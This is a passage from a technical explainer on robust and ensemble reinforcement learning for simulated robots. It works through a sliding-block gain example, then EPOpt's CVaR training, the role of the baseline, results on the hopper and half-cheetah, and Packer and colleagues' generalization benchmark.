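At m = 6 the cost is 36/(k(12 − k)). The product k(12 − k) is largest halfway between 0 and 12, so training gives k = 6. The cost is then 1, which is just the starting error, because the first push removes all of it. The same gain does the following at other masses:

| Mass | Each push multiplies the error by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | 1.125 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 1.04 |
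| 4 | −0.5 | 1.33 |
| 3 | −1 | infinite (oscillates forever) |
| 2 | −2 | infinite (error doubles at each push) |

The gain that is perfect at mass 6 is useless at mass 3. It fails only because the training objective includes a single mass. Neural networks, simulator errors and unfamiliar states do not contribute to the failure, which supports the first explanation given for the hopper.

The block is much less sensitive to mass than the hopper, though. At mass 5 its penalty is only 4 percent higher, while the hoppers that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained at one mass fell when the mass changed slightly.

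### Training at masses 3, 6 and 9

Now suppose that the three masses are equally likely and one gain has to serve all of them. The average cost is

⅓ · [ 9/(k(6 − k)) + 36/(k(12 − k)) + 81/(k(18 − k)) ]

The first term grows without bound as k approaches 6, so the lightest block sets a hard limit on the gain. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, for linear systems in general, the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilize a set of settings that has nonzero probability.

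The best average comes from a gain of about 4.2. A cautious designer might prefer to make the worst of the three costs as low as possible. Mass 3 suffers from overshooting and mass 9 from slow correction, so the best compromise makes the two equally bad:

k/3 − 1 = 1 − k/9, which gives k = 4.5

| Gain | Cost at mass 3 | Cost at mass 6 | Cost at mass 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (trained at mass 6) | infinite | 1 | 1.125 | infinite |
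| 4.2 (best average) | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| 4.5 (best worst case) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.24 |

Either gain cures the failure, and the price is a 7 to 10 percent higher cost at mass 6.

Optimizing the average and optimizing the worst share of episodes give similar results here because an infinite cost at mass 3 would make the average infinite too. The hopper's return is bounded, so a policy that falls at once in one setting out of ten still keeps about nine-tenths of its average return. The choice between the two goals therefore matters more for the hopper.

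The best gain also depends on how likely each mass is. If the block's mass instead follows the source distribution for the hopper's torso mass, the gain with the lowest average cost rises to about 5.2. Its average cost is only 1.07, but its cost at mass 3 is 2.2. Light blocks are rare under this distribution, so their costs have little effect on the average. The gain of 4.5 would keep every cost at or below 1.33 and raise the average to about 1.09.

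Infinite costs also cause a problem in training. Fujinami and colleagues improve the gain in small steps, each time leaving out any system that the current gain fails to stabilize, because its cost has no usable slope. If this procedure started at k = 6 on the three blocks, it would leave out mass 3. Training on masses 6 and 9 alone would then raise the gain to about 7, further from the gains that work for mass 3. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, avoid this by starting from a gain that stabilizes every sampled system and shortening any step that would destabilize one. Reinforcement learning with fixed-length episodes doesn't have this problem, because every cost is finite and the large cost at mass 3 pushes the gain down.

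The block is too simple to represent the hopper in one respect. Every gain is best for some mass, so training on a single block of mass 4.5 would give the cautious gain without an ensemble. The only difficulty would be knowing to choose that mass. For the hopper, no single training mass was enough, and a network with thousands of weights can behave in ways that are not optimal at any one mass.

### The price of a wider range

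For any range of masses from a lightest value L to a heaviest value H, the same balancing argument gives the best worst-case gain, 2LH/(L + H). The worst cost is then (L + H)²/(4LH). For ranges centered on 6:

| Range of masses | Gain | Cost at mass 6 | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 5.83 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 3 to 9 | 4.5 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| 2 to 10 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| 1 to 11 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 3.27 |

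A little variation in mass barely raises the cost at mass 6, but the range from 1 to 11 nearly doubles it. The controller has to push gently enough for a block of mass 1, so it is slow with heavier ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same effect in robots, where a policy trained on widely different physics may move conservatively even on the intended robot.

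### A controller that remembers its first push

The first push reveals the mass. If the error was 1 before a push with gain k and is v₁ afterward, then m = k/(1 − v₁). With k = 4.5, for example, an error that goes from 1 to −0.5 means a mass of 3. A controller that remembers the push can then switch to the gain k = m and stop the block with the second one. Its total cost is

1 + (1 − k/m)²

where k is now the gain of the first push only. A first gain of 4.5 again gives the best worst case, a cost of 1.25 at masses 3 and 9, against 1.33 for the best fixed gain. The best average comes from a first gain of about 4.04 and is about 1.18, against 1.23. Memory gains more when the range is wider. For masses from 1 to 11 it lowers the worst cost from 3.27 to 1.69.

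Control theorists have studied this problem for decades with random noise added. Åström (2018), in the lecture *Adaptive Control*, considers a system in which each push has an unknown effect b, which for the block is 1/m. If only the next step matters, the best gain is

b̂/(b̂² + P)

where b̂ is the average of the possible values of b and P is their variance. For three equally likely masses this gives the same 4.04. Treating b̂ as if it were exactly right would give 1/b̂, or 4.91, so the uncertainty itself calls for a gentler push. Åström calls the gentler rule cautious control.

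With noise, one push gives only a rough estimate of the mass, and a harder push gives a better one. A controller that looks many steps ahead may therefore push partly to learn the mass. Åström and Helmersson (1986) had to compute the best such rule numerically in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*. In the noise-free block example, any push reveals the mass exactly, so the figures for memory are better than they would be with noise.

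The controller also can't avoid the penalty for one badly judged push, because every push lasts a full step. The penalty for learning depends on how long a push must last. Carruth (2023) points out in *A Bounded Regret Strategy for Linear Dynamics with Unknown Control* that in a continuous-time version with noise, the controller can learn a lot about the effect of a push by pushing hard for a very short time, with only a finite penalty.

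### Masses outside the range

The gain of 4.5 fails at mass 2 because each push multiplies the error by −1.25. After ten pushes, the error is more than nine times its starting size. The gain fails at any mass of 2.25 or less, so it works for masses somewhat below the lightest one in training, but not far below.

Above the range, the cost rises but stays finite. It is 1.64 at mass 12 and 11.4 at mass 100, where the system responds slowly.

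The controller with memory still works at mass 2. Its first push changes the error from 1 to −1.25. The controller then calculates the mass, and its second push stops the block, for a total cost of 2.56. This works because the formula for m is true at every mass. A neural network that learned to infer masses between 3 and 9 might estimate a mass of 2 incorrectly. The first push also increases the size of the error, which is harmless for a block on ice but could end the episode for a hopper.

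In some settings, no controller can succeed. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) works out where this limit lies for a motorized cart on a frictionless slope of unknown angle. The cart can hold its place only if its motor can match the pull of gravity along the slope. A motor whose greatest force is half the cart's weight can hold it on slopes of up to 30 degrees. Memory helps a policy infer the angle, but no policy can hold the cart on a steeper slope.

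### A body that must not fall

The policy for the block fails only when the block is lighter than expected. A heavier block moves too little with each push, but the slow response does no harm. The hopper's policy also fails when the hopper is heavier than expected, because the hopper falls if the corrections are too weak.

To represent this, suppose that the error is a lean that grows by a factor a at each step if the controller does nothing:

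next lean = (a − k/m) · lean

Gravity tips light and heavy bodies at the same rate, so a does not depend on m. The gain now has to lie between m(a − 1) and m(a + 1), which gives it a lower limit as well as an upper one. The gain that removes the lean in one push at mass 6 is 6a, and it works only between two masses:

| Growth per step (a) | Gain tuned to mass 6 | Masses at which it works | Fixed gains that work at 3, 6 and 9 |
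|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the block on ice) | 6 | above 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 3.6 to 18 | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 to 12 | none |
| 3 | 18 | 4.5 to 9 | none |

The range narrows as the body tips faster, and from a = 2 upward no fixed gain stabilizes all three masses. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026) prove in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* that a controller with memory can still stabilize two masses too far apart for any fixed gain.

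An error in the growth rate can be more serious than an error in the mass. In an example from Fujinami and colleagues, the cost function penalizes effort heavily, so the best controller corrects only slightly more than it has to. A controller designed for a growth rate of a = 1.01 fails when the true value is 1.05.

Even with tipping added, the linear model does not reproduce the hopper results. One memoryless hopper policy worked at every torso mass from 3 to 9, which is possible in this model only if a is below 2. With a below 2, the gain tuned to mass 6 works at least from mass 4 to mass 12, but the hopper's mass-6 policy failed at masses only slightly different from 6. The hopper's extra sensitivity probably comes from features the model omits, such as the timing of each landing and the lean limit that ends the episode.

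## How does ensemble training work, step by step?

For the sliding block, simple algebra gives the best gain for any set of masses. The hopper's policy has thousands of weights and its settings vary continuously, so the training software has to estimate from sampled episodes which changes to the weights would help. It also needs a single measure of performance that covers many settings.

### Maximizing the average return

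Single-setting training maximizes η(θ, p₀), the average return in one setting. The simplest form of ensemble training replaces this with an average over the source distribution P:

maximize E[η(θ, p)] over the weights θ, with p drawn from P

To estimate this quantity, the software draws a setting, runs one episode in it, and repeats this many times. The policy-gradient formula stays the same. The only change to an ordinary training program is writing new physical values into the simulator before each episode.

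A policy can have a high average return and still fail in some settings. Suppose policy A returns 3,500 in 80 percent of settings but falls early in the rest, returning 700, while policy B returns 2,900 in every setting. A's average is 2,940, so this objective ranks A above B.

Robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines whose behavior is uncertain, traditionally maximizes the return in the worst possible setting. That would favor B, but the choice then depends entirely on a single setting. If the distribution includes one setting in which every policy falls immediately, all policies look equally bad.

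### Maximizing the worst share

EPOpt uses a compromise, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome within the worst ε share of cases. Financial analysts use it to measure how bad the bad outcomes are. Rajeswaran and colleagues state the objective as

maximize ∫ η(θ, p) P(p) dp over the settings p with η(θ, p) ≤ y,
where y satisfies Prob(η(θ, p) ≤ y) = ε

With ε = 0.1, the policy's return is at or below the cutoff y in exactly one-tenth of settings. The integral adds up the returns in those settings, weighted by how likely each one is. Dividing by ε would give the CVaR, but ε is constant, so this would not change which policy weights are best.

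The worst settings depend on the policy. If training improves the hopper's balance with a light torso, light-torso settings may no longer be in the worst tenth, and slippery-floor settings may replace them.

When ε = 1, the objective is the plain average, and as ε shrinks toward 0, it approaches the worst case. For the two invented policies, the worst tenth averages 700 for A and 2,900 for B. B scores higher for every ε below about 0.93.

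### One update of EPOpt

Each update to the policy takes five steps:

1. Draw 240 settings from the source distribution.
2. Run one episode of the current policy in each, keeping the physical parameters fixed throughout the episode.
3. Compute the return of each episode and find the cutoff Q, the ε-percentile of the 240 returns.
4. Keep the episodes with returns at or below Q. With ε = 0.1, this keeps 24 episodes and discards 216.
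5. Make one TRPO update using only the kept episodes.

The software then draws 240 new settings and starts again. Step 3 ranks episodes by their discounted return, while the published results are undiscounted sums of rewards. EPOpt also has an optional phase that uses data from the target to shift the source distribution toward it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues' published algorithm always draws settings from the same distribution. Settings in which the policy does badly gain influence only because the algorithm discards the other episodes, although the paper describes the method as sampling those settings more often.

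Any policy-gradient method that learns from batches of episodes works for step 5, but performance was significantly worse when Rajeswaran and colleagues replaced TRPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method.

### A round with ten episodes

The invented batch below has ten episodes instead of 240 and shows only two of the physical parameters. The example uses ε = 0.3 so that more than one episode remains after the selection.

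| Episode | Torso mass | Friction | Return | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 3,400 | no |
| 2 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 3,300 | no |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 700 | yes |
| 4 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 3,100 | no |
| 5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3,450 | no |
| 6 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 900 | yes |
| 7 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 3,350 | no |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2,900 | no |
| 9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1,100 | yes |
| 10 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 2,400 | no |

The ten episodes have an average return of 2,460. The third-lowest return, 1,100, is the cutoff, and the three kept episodes average 900. Training with ε = 0.3 uses only those three episodes and is aimed at raising the 900, whereas training with ε = 1 would use all ten and be aimed at raising the 2,460.

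### What the value baseline does

A policy-gradient update makes the actions in an episode more likely if the episode's return is above a baseline, which is a prediction of the return, and less likely if it is below. When all episodes count (ε = 1), subtracting a constant baseline does not change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1, so no update can make every episode more likely, and a constant added to every score cancels out on average. The baseline then only reduces noise, though Rajeswaran and colleagues found that they still needed it for good results.

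With ε below 1, the constant no longer cancels, because an update can make all the kept episodes likelier at the expense of the discarded ones. Because of the bonus for staying up, even the hopper's failures have positive returns. Treating each kept episode as a single action gives these scores:

| Episode | Return | Score without a baseline | Score with baseline 900 (average of the kept) | Score with baseline 1,100 (the cutoff) |
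|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 | +700 | −200 | −400 |
| 6 | 900 | +900 | 0 | −200 |
| 9 | 1,100 | +1,100 | +200 | 0 |

The update makes all three failures more likely if there is no baseline, but using the cutoff as the baseline makes the two worst failures less likely and does not change the probability of the third.

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) proves that the cutoff is the correct baseline for this objective. It also gives an example in which applying the ordinary gradient formula to the worst samples produces an arbitrarily large error.

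EPOpt instead uses a simple linear prediction of the remaining return at each time step as its baseline. It fits this prediction only to the kept episodes, so its scores resemble those in the column for baseline 900. That shifts every kept episode's score 200 in the wrong direction from its correct value. EPOpt's baseline also varies with time, so it can separate good actions from bad ones within an episode, which the table cannot show.

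Rajeswaran and colleagues justify using a baseline by its results. They trained for 100 updates with ε = 1 and a baseline, then switched to ε = 0.1. Training continued to work if they kept the baseline, but performance dropped very quickly without it. The proof by Tamar and colleagues, however, does not cover this version. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods like EPOpt's often accept some bias to reduce noise, and so may lose the guarantee of convergence.

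### Why training starts with ε = 1

An untrained hopper falls in almost every episode, and the worst tenth are the episodes in which it fell soonest. Training on only those would discard the few episodes in which the hopper happened to hop. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that using small values of ε from the start made learning unstable. They therefore ran the first 100 of 200 updates with ε = 1, which keeps every episode, and the last 100 with the chosen ε.

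Greenberg and colleagues call this problem blindness to success and demonstrate it in a small maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts one point, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in one episode out of five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The policy that scores best on its worst 5 percent of episodes takes a longer path around the zone.

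A standard CVaR algorithm never learned to take the long path. At times up to half of the episodes in a batch followed it, but none was ever among the worst 5 percent, the only episodes the algorithm learns from. In most updates, all of those worst episodes had reached neither the guard nor the target and had the same return of −32. Each one's return minus the cutoff was then zero, so the update was zero too.

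Greenberg and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that such an algorithm escapes. For example, if each batch has 400 episodes, training keeps the worst 5 percent, and a quarter of all episodes share the lowest possible return, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million.

Their remedy is to lower ε gradually from 1 over the first 80 percent of training while drawing difficult conditions more often. Both parts were necessary in the maze. Lowering ε gradually without the extra difficult conditions produced a policy that took the short path, and so did starting from a policy trained on the average return. EPOpt's schedule therefore assumes that the best policy on average is a good starting point for a robust one, which is not true in the maze. The assumption is plausible for the hopper, which has to adjust its hop to cope with a heavier torso but does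 not need a completely different way of moving.

Starting with ε = 1 does not stop training from wasting episodes later. With ε = 0.1, each of the last 100 updates learns from 24 episodes. In most of these, the hopper fell early, so they contain far fewer steps than 24 full episodes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) still lists the discarded episodes and the blindness to success as the main weaknesses of this kind of training. Its method adds an objective that can learn from every episode, and it learned much more efficiently in the paper's tests.

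Luo and Delage also describe return capping, a 2025 method that keeps all the episodes but lowers any return above the cutoff to the cutoff. In the invented batch, the seven good episodes would each count as 1,100, and the average would be 1,040. The good episodes would then score 60 points above average, so the update would make their actions more likely instead of ignoring them.

Capping still hides the difference between a good episode and an excellent one, since returns of 2,400 and 3,450 both become 1,100. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) tested capping on a simulated four-legged robot with randomized joint gain and damping, using the worst quarter of outcomes as the objective. Capping and another method that targets CVaR directly tended to learn less from successes, because both give less weight to episodes with high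 returns.

### A hard setting or bad luck?

EPOpt's objective ranks settings by their average return, but the algorithm runs only one episode in each setting and ranks the episodes. An episode's return also depends on the starting pose and the random torques the policy uses to explore. Episode 9 in the invented batch has the average mass (6.0) and friction (2.0), so the setting was easy and the hopper was probably just unlucky.

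Unlucky episodes can make up a large part of the selection. For example, if the policy always falls in one-tenth of settings and falls by chance in one-tenth of episodes in the others, a batch of 240 episodes will contain about 24 falls from hard settings and 22 from bad luck. If their returns are similar, nearly half of the 24 selected episodes will come from settings the policy can already handle.

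Running ten episodes in each setting would rank the settings with much less noise, but the same 240 episodes would then cover only 24 settings. The worst tenth would contain two or three settings.

Learning from unlucky episodes has some benefit, since it can make the policy less sensitive to its starting pose. Rajeswaran and colleagues measured how much returns varied between episodes in the same setting. For the policy trained with ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile nearly matched the average, so bad luck lowered its returns only slightly.

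A simulator can separate the two causes because its setting is known and controllable. In Greenberg and colleagues' method, the sampler learns which conditions tend to produce low returns and draws them more often, and the method adjusts the weights to account for the changed odds. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the average cost in the worst 1 percent of episodes by 28 percent. On the same measure, the standard CVaR algorithm did worse than ordinary training on the average return.

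A low return can also mean that no policy could do better. If a heavy torso limits the hopper's speed, its episodes may stay in the worst tenth long after the policy has learned to handle them as well as possible.

### The hopper with four varying parameters

A second hopper experiment separates the effect of varied physics from that of training on the worst episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared a policy trained only at the average setting with ensemble policies trained with different values of ε. The source distribution varied four parameters, each following a normal distribution cut off at both ends:

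| Parameter | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 3 to 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Ground friction | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Joint damping | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Armature | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

They tested each policy on a grid of settings. The table below lists the returns and the share of results under 2,500, which is derived from their percentiles. They use a return of 2,500 as a rough mark for a hopper that lasts the whole episode.

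| Training | Average | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Share below 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average setting only | 1,710 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 | 3,088 | 50–75% |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 | 3,557 | 25–50% |
| ε = 0.75 | 3,133 | 1,516 | 2,187 | 3,363 | 3,486 | 25–50% |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 | 3,481 | 25–50% |
| ε = 0.4 | 3,126 | 1,241 | 3,114 | 3,412 | 3,504 | 10–25% |
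| ε = 0.3 | 3,121 | 1,635 | 3,251 | 3,395 | 3,477 | 10–25% |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 | 3,423 | 10–25% |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 | 3,336 | 5–10% |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 | 2,966 | 5–10% |

Varying the physics during training accounts for most of the improvement in a typical setting. With ε = 1, the median return is 3,461, compared with 1,323 for the policy trained at the average setting. But the ensemble policy still returns 1,928 or less in a quarter of the tests. Training on the worst tenth removes most of these low returns, raising the 10th percentile from 1,354 to 2,848.

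The median return is about 5 percent lower, 3,286 against 3,461. For a hopper that lasts the whole episode, that means moving at about 2.3 meters per second instead of 2.5. But at least 15 percent of the tests move from below 2,500 to above it. The trade is worthwhile for someone who has to run the policy on a single unknown hopper and for whom a fall is expensive. It is less attractive if the true setting is probably close to the average, or if the only loss from a fall is the reward.

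The reported average return also falls by 5 percent, from 3,224 for ε = 1 to 3,063 for training on the worst tenth, but the 3,224 is inconsistent with the percentiles in the same row. The 90th percentile there is 3,604. Even if every result below it were as high as the percentiles allow, the best tenth would have to average more than 5,000 to bring the overall average to 3,224. The rows for ε = 0.75 and 0.5 have the same problem. If the percentiles are correct, the true average for ε = 1 is probably no higher than about 3,100, and training on the worst tenth may not have lowered the average.

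Smaller values of ε are not always better. With ε = 0.05, each update learns from only 12 episodes. The median falls 15 percent below the median for ε = 1, and the 10th percentile is lower than with ε = 0.1. The policy trained with ε = 0.1 still fails sometimes, since its 5th percentile is only 1,618.

As ε shrinks from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5, the 10th percentile rises from 1,354 to 1,516 and then falls to 1,196, which suggests that some differences between neighboring rows come from chance. The general pattern of fewer very low returns at small ε is much clearer than the ranking of any two adjacent values.

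The test grid probably also favors small ε. Training draws most settings from near the middle of each range, while an evenly spaced grid gives the extremes as much weight as the center. The policy trained with ε = 1 would probably fail less often on settings drawn from the source distribution than it did on the grid.

### Ensemble training in 2026

Robotics researchers now mostly train policies in thousands of simulations at once on graphics processors (GPUs). In *MorFiC*, Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for four-legged robots in 4,096 parallel simulations. Whenever a simulation starts a new episode, the software draws new masses and joint limits for the robot and keeps them until the episode ends.

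Training took 400 million steps, about 98,000 per copy, and roughly 4,000 updates, so each copy ran only about 24 steps between updates. EPOpt's selection depends on the return of a complete episode, so using it here would require extra record-keeping. This may be one reason many current systems maximize the average return, as in domain randomization.

The baseline is now usually a separate neural network. It is needed only during training, so it can use information that a real robot cannot measure. Mishra and colleagues argue that a baseline that isn't given the body's parameters predicts an average over many bodies, which makes actions on atypical bodies look better or worse than they are.

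They tested this on recorded episodes by counting how often each baseline treated a good action as bad or the reverse. On the AlienGo robot, which is much heavier than any body in training, the error rate was 32 percent without information about the body and 26 percent with their method. On the even heavier B1 robot, the error rate was 18 percent without that information and 27 percent with their method, and no version of the policy walked properly. Information about the body thus improves the baseline in some cases, but not reliably for bodies far from those in training.

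The cost ranges widely:

| Trained policy | Parallel copies | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | thousands | 15 minutes |
| Four-legged walking on varied bodies | 4,096 | about 2 to 3 hours |
| Humanoid picking up and carrying objects | 4,096 | about 140 hours |
| Humanoid copying recorded human movements | 8,192 | about 9,200 hours |

The 15-minute figure comes from *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, which used a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Its training algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, can reuse old experience, which PPO cannot. The simulations varied the physics and terrain and pushed the robot. The carrying policy, from *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026), also used one RTX 4090 and took another 60 hours to learn to work in pairs.

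The policy that took the most computation to train is HoloMotion-1, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, trained on 64 GPUs for about six days. It needed that much mainly because of its task, which involved training a large network on more than 2,000 hours of human movement. Varying the physics adds little computation itself, because the software just draws some random numbers at each reset, but the policy may need more practice to cope with the variation.

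The following ranges come from the training of HoloMotion-1, which controls a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints:

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass added to the pelvis and torso | −1 to +2 kg |
| Shift in the torso's center of mass | up to 7.5 cm forward or back, 10 cm sideways or vertically |
| Static friction | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Sliding friction | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Bounciness of contacts | 0 to 0.5 |
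| Strength of the joint controllers | 90% to 110% |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0, 1 or 2 control steps |
| Unevenness of the ground | 0 to 4 cm |
| Random pushes | every 1 to 3 seconds, changing horizontal speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction |

The software also adds noise to the sensor readings and varies the starting pose. The pushes and varied starts put the robot into states it would rarely reach on its own, rather than representing uncertainty about a physical constant. This gives the robot practice in the kind of unfamiliar states that made single-setting walkers fall.

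Chen and colleagues draw each value uniformly, so the ends of a range are as likely as the middle. EPOpt's normal distribution puts only about 12 of a batch's 240 torso masses within 0.5 of either limit, while a uniform distribution over the same range would put about 40 there. Uniform sampling therefore gives extreme settings more influence on training, even when ε = 1 and no episodes are discarded.

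## Do the gains hold for other bodies, parameters and algorithms?

Most of the evidence so far comes from one body, the hopper, and one training algorithm, TRPO. The hopper topples unusually easily, so results from it may exaggerate how fragile single-setting policies are and how much ensemble training helps. Later studies changed the tasks, the physical parameters and the algorithms, and one of them seems at first to contradict EPOpt.

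### The half-cheetah

Rajeswaran and colleagues repeated their four-parameter experiment on the half-cheetah, with this source distribution:

| Parameter | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso and head mass | 3 to 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Ground friction | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Joint damping | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Armature | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.04 |

The mass range is the same as the hopper's, but the ranges for the other three parameters are wider relative to their means. Friction, for example, varies by up to 40 percent either way, compared with the hopper's 25 percent.

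The paper reports that the policy trained with ε = 0.1 performed well in every setting in the source distribution. The returns appear only as a heat map over settings, without a table of percentiles like the hopper's. The result shows that ensemble training can work on a second body. It doesn't show how badly the single-setting policy did there, or whether training on the worst tenth beat training on the average.

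### Six tasks, each in three versions

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much broader test. Four of their six tasks are small classic control problems:

- CartPole: push a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it.
- MountainCar: push a car to the top of a hill.
- Acrobot: swing up a two-link pendulum.
- Pendulum: hold a pendulum upright.

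The other two are the hopper and the half-cheetah, in a simulator called Roboschool.

Every task has a fixed version with the default physical parameters, a random version that redraws them at each reset, and an extreme version that redraws them from outside the random version's ranges. For the hopper:

| Parameter | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 |
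| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the extreme version, all the parameters are outside their random ranges. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one. The drop in performance is therefore partly a result of how they chose the ranges, so the comparison between training methods is more informative than the size of the drop.

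They measured the share of episodes in which the policy reached a goal, rather than the return. The hopper and the half-cheetah had to walk 20 meters. A heavier torso changes how much energy the body uses, which changes the return, but the 20-meter goal is the same for every body.

Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes and was then tested on 1,000. Packer and colleagues searched over learning rates and other training settings for every method and ran the search five times, for a total of 49,410 experiments.

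### How the three scores work

Training and testing on each of the three versions gives nine success rates, which Packer and colleagues condense into three scores:

- Default: train on the fixed version and test on it.
- Interpolation: train on the random version and test on it.
- Extrapolation: the geometric mean of three success rates, from training on fixed and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

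The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the three rates, which is the cube root of their product. Rates of 60, 10 and 30 percent would give a score of 26, compared with an ordinary average of 33. If any rate were zero, the score would be zero.

Two of the three rates in the extrapolation score come from policies trained in one fixed setting. Only the third measures how a policy trained on varied physics performs outside its training range, and the published tables do not list it separately. A low extrapolation score may therefore be due more to single-setting training than to ensemble training.

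### Results with PPO

Packer and colleagues combined each training scheme with two basic algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic). A2C is an older policy-gradient method that updates the policy every few steps, without PPO's limit on the size of each change. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks. Only the RL² networks have memory.

| Training method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
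|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.40 | 85.15 | 59.26 |
| A2C | 78.14 | 76.63 | 63.72 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.46 | 7.68 | 2.35 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.22 | 29.93 | 21.36 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.79 | 46.32 | 33.54 |

The two walking bodies gave very different results with PPO:

| Body and method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 85.54 | 39.68 | 10.36 |
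| Hopper, EPOpt with PPO | 58.62 | 80.78 | 21.39 |
| Half-cheetah, PPO | 96.62 | 95.02 | 38.51 |
| Half-cheetah, EPOpt with PPO | 99.76 | 99.28 | 53.41 |

On the half-cheetah, plain PPO trained on varied physics succeeded 95 percent of the time, so EPOpt had little room to improve within the training range. On the hopper, plain PPO succeeded in only 40 percent of varied settings, and EPOpt doubled that rate.

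The hopper figures are noisy. EPOpt's default score of 58.62 has a standard deviation of 47.51 over five runs, about what three nearly perfect runs and two complete failures would produce. Training on the random version gave a higher average and a smaller spread than training on the fixed one. Packer and colleagues noticed something similar elsewhere, with added variation sometimes producing a better policy even for the fixed version.

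EPOpt's lead over PPO in the six-task averages depends heavily on the pendulum. There, plain PPO scored 0 on the fixed version and 31.80 on interpolation, against 100 and 77.34 for EPOpt with PPO. Without the pendulum, the averages become:

| Five tasks, without the pendulum | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 93.9 | 78.3 | 58.0 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 82.5 | 86.7 | 60.2 |

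EPOpt keeps a moderate lead on interpolation, nearly all of which comes from the hopper. It loses its lead on the default score, and its lead on extrapolation shrinks to about two points.

The results on the fixed pendulum must also reflect something other than robustness, because the physics did not vary there and EPOpt had no hard settings to select. EPOpt with PPO learned from batches of 100 complete episodes, while plain PPO learned from much shorter stretches of 128 to 512 steps. The larger batches may have helped on the pendulum, and possibly on the hopper too.

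In another respect, the comparison put EPOpt at a disadvantage. Its first 100 updates used ε = 1 and took up 10,000 of the 15,000 episodes. That left 50 updates with ε = 0.1, each based on 10 episodes. The original hopper experiment had 100 updates with the smaller ε, each based on 24 episodes.

Extreme settings were sometimes easier. On MountainCar, plain PPO scored 84.12 on interpolation and 90.21 on extrapolation. Packer and colleagues found that the car got a very strong push in much of the extreme range, so even a policy trained on the fixed version could reach the top quickly.

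In videos, the half-cheetah leaned forward when its policy was trained on the random or extreme versions, and its strides became shorter and stiffer as the training settings became more extreme. This made it slower but helped it survive settings that would trip a body with a long stride. The block on ice called for the same kind of caution, with gentler pushes for a wider range of masses.

### Why EPOpt failed with A2C

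EPOpt combined with A2C learned almost nothing, even on the fixed versions. Packer and colleagues point out that EPOpt helped PPO only on the pendulum, the hopper and the half-cheetah, and suggest that it needs tasks whose actions are continuous numbers rather than choices from a short list. This can't explain the failure with A2C, because that combination scored 0 on all three of those tasks.

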